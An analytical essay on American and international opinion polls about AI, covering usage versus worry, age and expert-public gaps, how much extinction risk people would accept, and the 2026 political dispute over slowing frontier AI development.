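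In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 65.9 per cent said that AI lets humanity "push beyond its current limits" and 69.5 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes. The two shares add up to 135 per cent, so at least 35 per cent held both views.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closest to asking whether people trust AI that outperforms humans. Even if AI proved more accurate than people at reading medical scans, 81 per cent of respondents would want a person to read them too. Adding a human reader may lower average accuracy but still prevent a rare, serious failure. The answers don't show whether respondents had such failures in mind.

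### Why people use what worries them

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Seventy-two per cent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024, and 27 per cent used AI every day. Half of all respondents said they were worried about AI, as did 48 per cent of daily users. Respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, so the exact figures are less certain than Pew's.

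People can use AI while worrying about it. As Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, commented, "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". Nearly a third of employed respondents said their job requires them to use AI. Others use it for work they can check, or where a mistake does little harm. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

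People can also benefit from their own use of AI and be harmed by everyone else's. Suppose 100 people can each gain 10 from using AI, but each user does 0.2 of harm to every one of the 100, including herself, for example by filling the internet with false information. Each person is 9.8 better off using AI whatever the others do, so everyone uses it. But each then suffers 20 of harm from the 100 users and ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had used it. Each of them could truthfully tell a pollster that using AI is good for them and that AI is bad for society.

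The answers to ABC's two questions fit this pattern, as do those in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, where half of voters called AI good for their daily life but only 37 per cent called it good for society. The answers also fit a less flattering explanation, that people know their own experience but form their view of society from alarming news, and the polls can't show which explanation is right.

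### Users, young people and other countries

Regular users of AI are more hopeful than non-users, though many still worry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years.

| Use of AI in the past month | Positive | Equal | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 37% | 29% |
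| Once to a few times | 14% | 39% | 40% |
| Never | 9% | 22% | 54% |

Use may make people more hopeful, or hopeful people may be more willing to use AI. Differences between age groups suggest that use alone does not make people hopeful. In the same survey, 37 per cent of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47 per cent of the younger group expected a negative effect, compared with 30 per cent of the older group. NORC (2026) also found that young adults used AI the most. They may be gloomier because they have more of their working lives ahead of them. In Annenberg's survey, 69 per cent of young adults expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with half of those aged 65 and over.

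In an earlier round, in February and March, Annenberg asked about AI in medical research, and 57 per cent expected a positive effect and 16 per cent a negative one. It was the only one of the 13 areas in the two rounds where more people were hopeful than worried. Kennedy and colleagues report that 74 per cent of Americans would give AI at least a small role in forecasting the weather and 66 per cent in developing medicines, while about two-thirds would give it none in judging whether two people could fall in love. The public is thus most willing to use AI in fields where some of its gains are best documented, and where people can test a forecast or a drug before they depend on it.

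These polls all surveyed Americans, who are unusually worried about AI. In a 25-country survey Pew published in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. People in these countries can use many of the same systems, so the gap probably has more to do with their economies, governments and expectations than with the systems themselves.

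### Experts and the public

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after reading the 2023 poll in which 72 per cent of voters wanted a slowdown that elite and popular opinion seemed to diverge. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed in 2024 expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But 57 per cent of the experts and 55 per cent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. People who know more about AI, or work on it, seem more hopeful about its effects but no more satisfied with their control over its use.

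The gap is harder to measure on extinction. A third of the public said in ABC's poll that AI brings a "high risk" of human extinction, while median estimates from AI researchers have been 5 or 10 per cent. These answers need not conflict, because what people call "high" depends on the outcome. Most would call a 5 per cent chance of rain low but a 5 per cent chance of a plane crash high. ABC's question measures how many people are alarmed, but not what probability they have in mind.

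Comparisons between risks and benefits have the same problem. ABC News reported that as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier, but that doesn't mean people thought the two were equally likely.

### How much risk people would accept

The economic models calculate the highest acceptable risk, with results such as 29 or 97 per cent, so the most useful poll would ask people what risk they would accept. Pollsters more often ask what conditions should be met before development goes ahead. In autumn 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted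 it as quickly as possible.

The condition "until it is safe" can't be turned into a probability. Suppose one person thinks superhuman AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and would accept 10 per cent, while another thinks the chance is 2 per cent and would accept 1 per cent. Both would choose to wait, although the first would accept ten times as much risk. The condition is also easy to choose if nobody mentions what people lose by waiting, such as treatments that would arrive too late to help them.

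A wish to slow down is also weak evidence of how much risk people would accept. Someone willing to accept a 10 per cent risk would still prefer a slower pace if it cut the risk to 5 per cent with only minor drawbacks.

A better survey would state both the benefit and the risk, for example a doubled life expectancy and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies, and vary the risk between random groups. If nearly as many people accepted a 10 per cent risk as a 1 per cent risk, their answers would reflect a general feeling about AI rather than a risk threshold usable in a model.

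The existing polls are more informative about the majority consent that Häggström asks for. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Americans who welcomed a slowdown outnumbered those who opposed one by four to one, so developers can't claim that the public in the leading AI country wants them to hurry.

### The dispute over pace

By September 2026, some developers of the most capable systems were also asking for a slower pace. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate.

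Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps on its own, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A company can let in evaluators without falling far behind its rivals, but competition makes slowing down alone much harder, even for a developer that thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

Employees also pressed the matter in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The Straits Times reports that a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, Jones's first model allows between 2.4 and 40 years of AI, depending on how quickly the value of extra wealth shrinks, so people who accept Hubinger's estimate can still disagree about how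 long to continue.

President Trump refused to slow AI down. The Los Angeles Times reports that he was concerned China would gain an advantage, and ABC News reports that he also called warnings about AI a "hoax". AI needs no special oversight if the warnings are a hoax, but if the danger is real and China would overtake a slower America, the government still has reason to require any safeguards that cause little delay. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, though the agreement is voluntary.

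The argument about China depends on how likely a country that slows down is to lose its lead, and on what happens if it does. Suppose American AI carries a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed and 3 per cent at a slower pace, and Chinese AI carries an 8 per cent risk if China is first. If China has a 20 per cent chance of being first when America goes at full speed, the total risk is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 per cent. If slowing down doubles China's chance to 40 per cent, the total risk falls to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 per cent. Slowing down would increase the risk only if it raised China's chance above 68 per cent.

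People will accept less delay if they think Chinese leadership in AI would be a disaster in itself, and more if they think China would slow down too. A rival might catch up, which is a good reason to consider the harm slowing down could do, but it doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefit. In the CBS poll, most Americans agreed with Trump that the country must stay ahead of China, yet wanted to slow down.

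In AP-NORC's poll, 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well. In ABC's poll, two-thirds of respondents, including 54 per cent of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. The White House had not changed its position by late October, when spokeswoman Liz Huston said that Trump was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.
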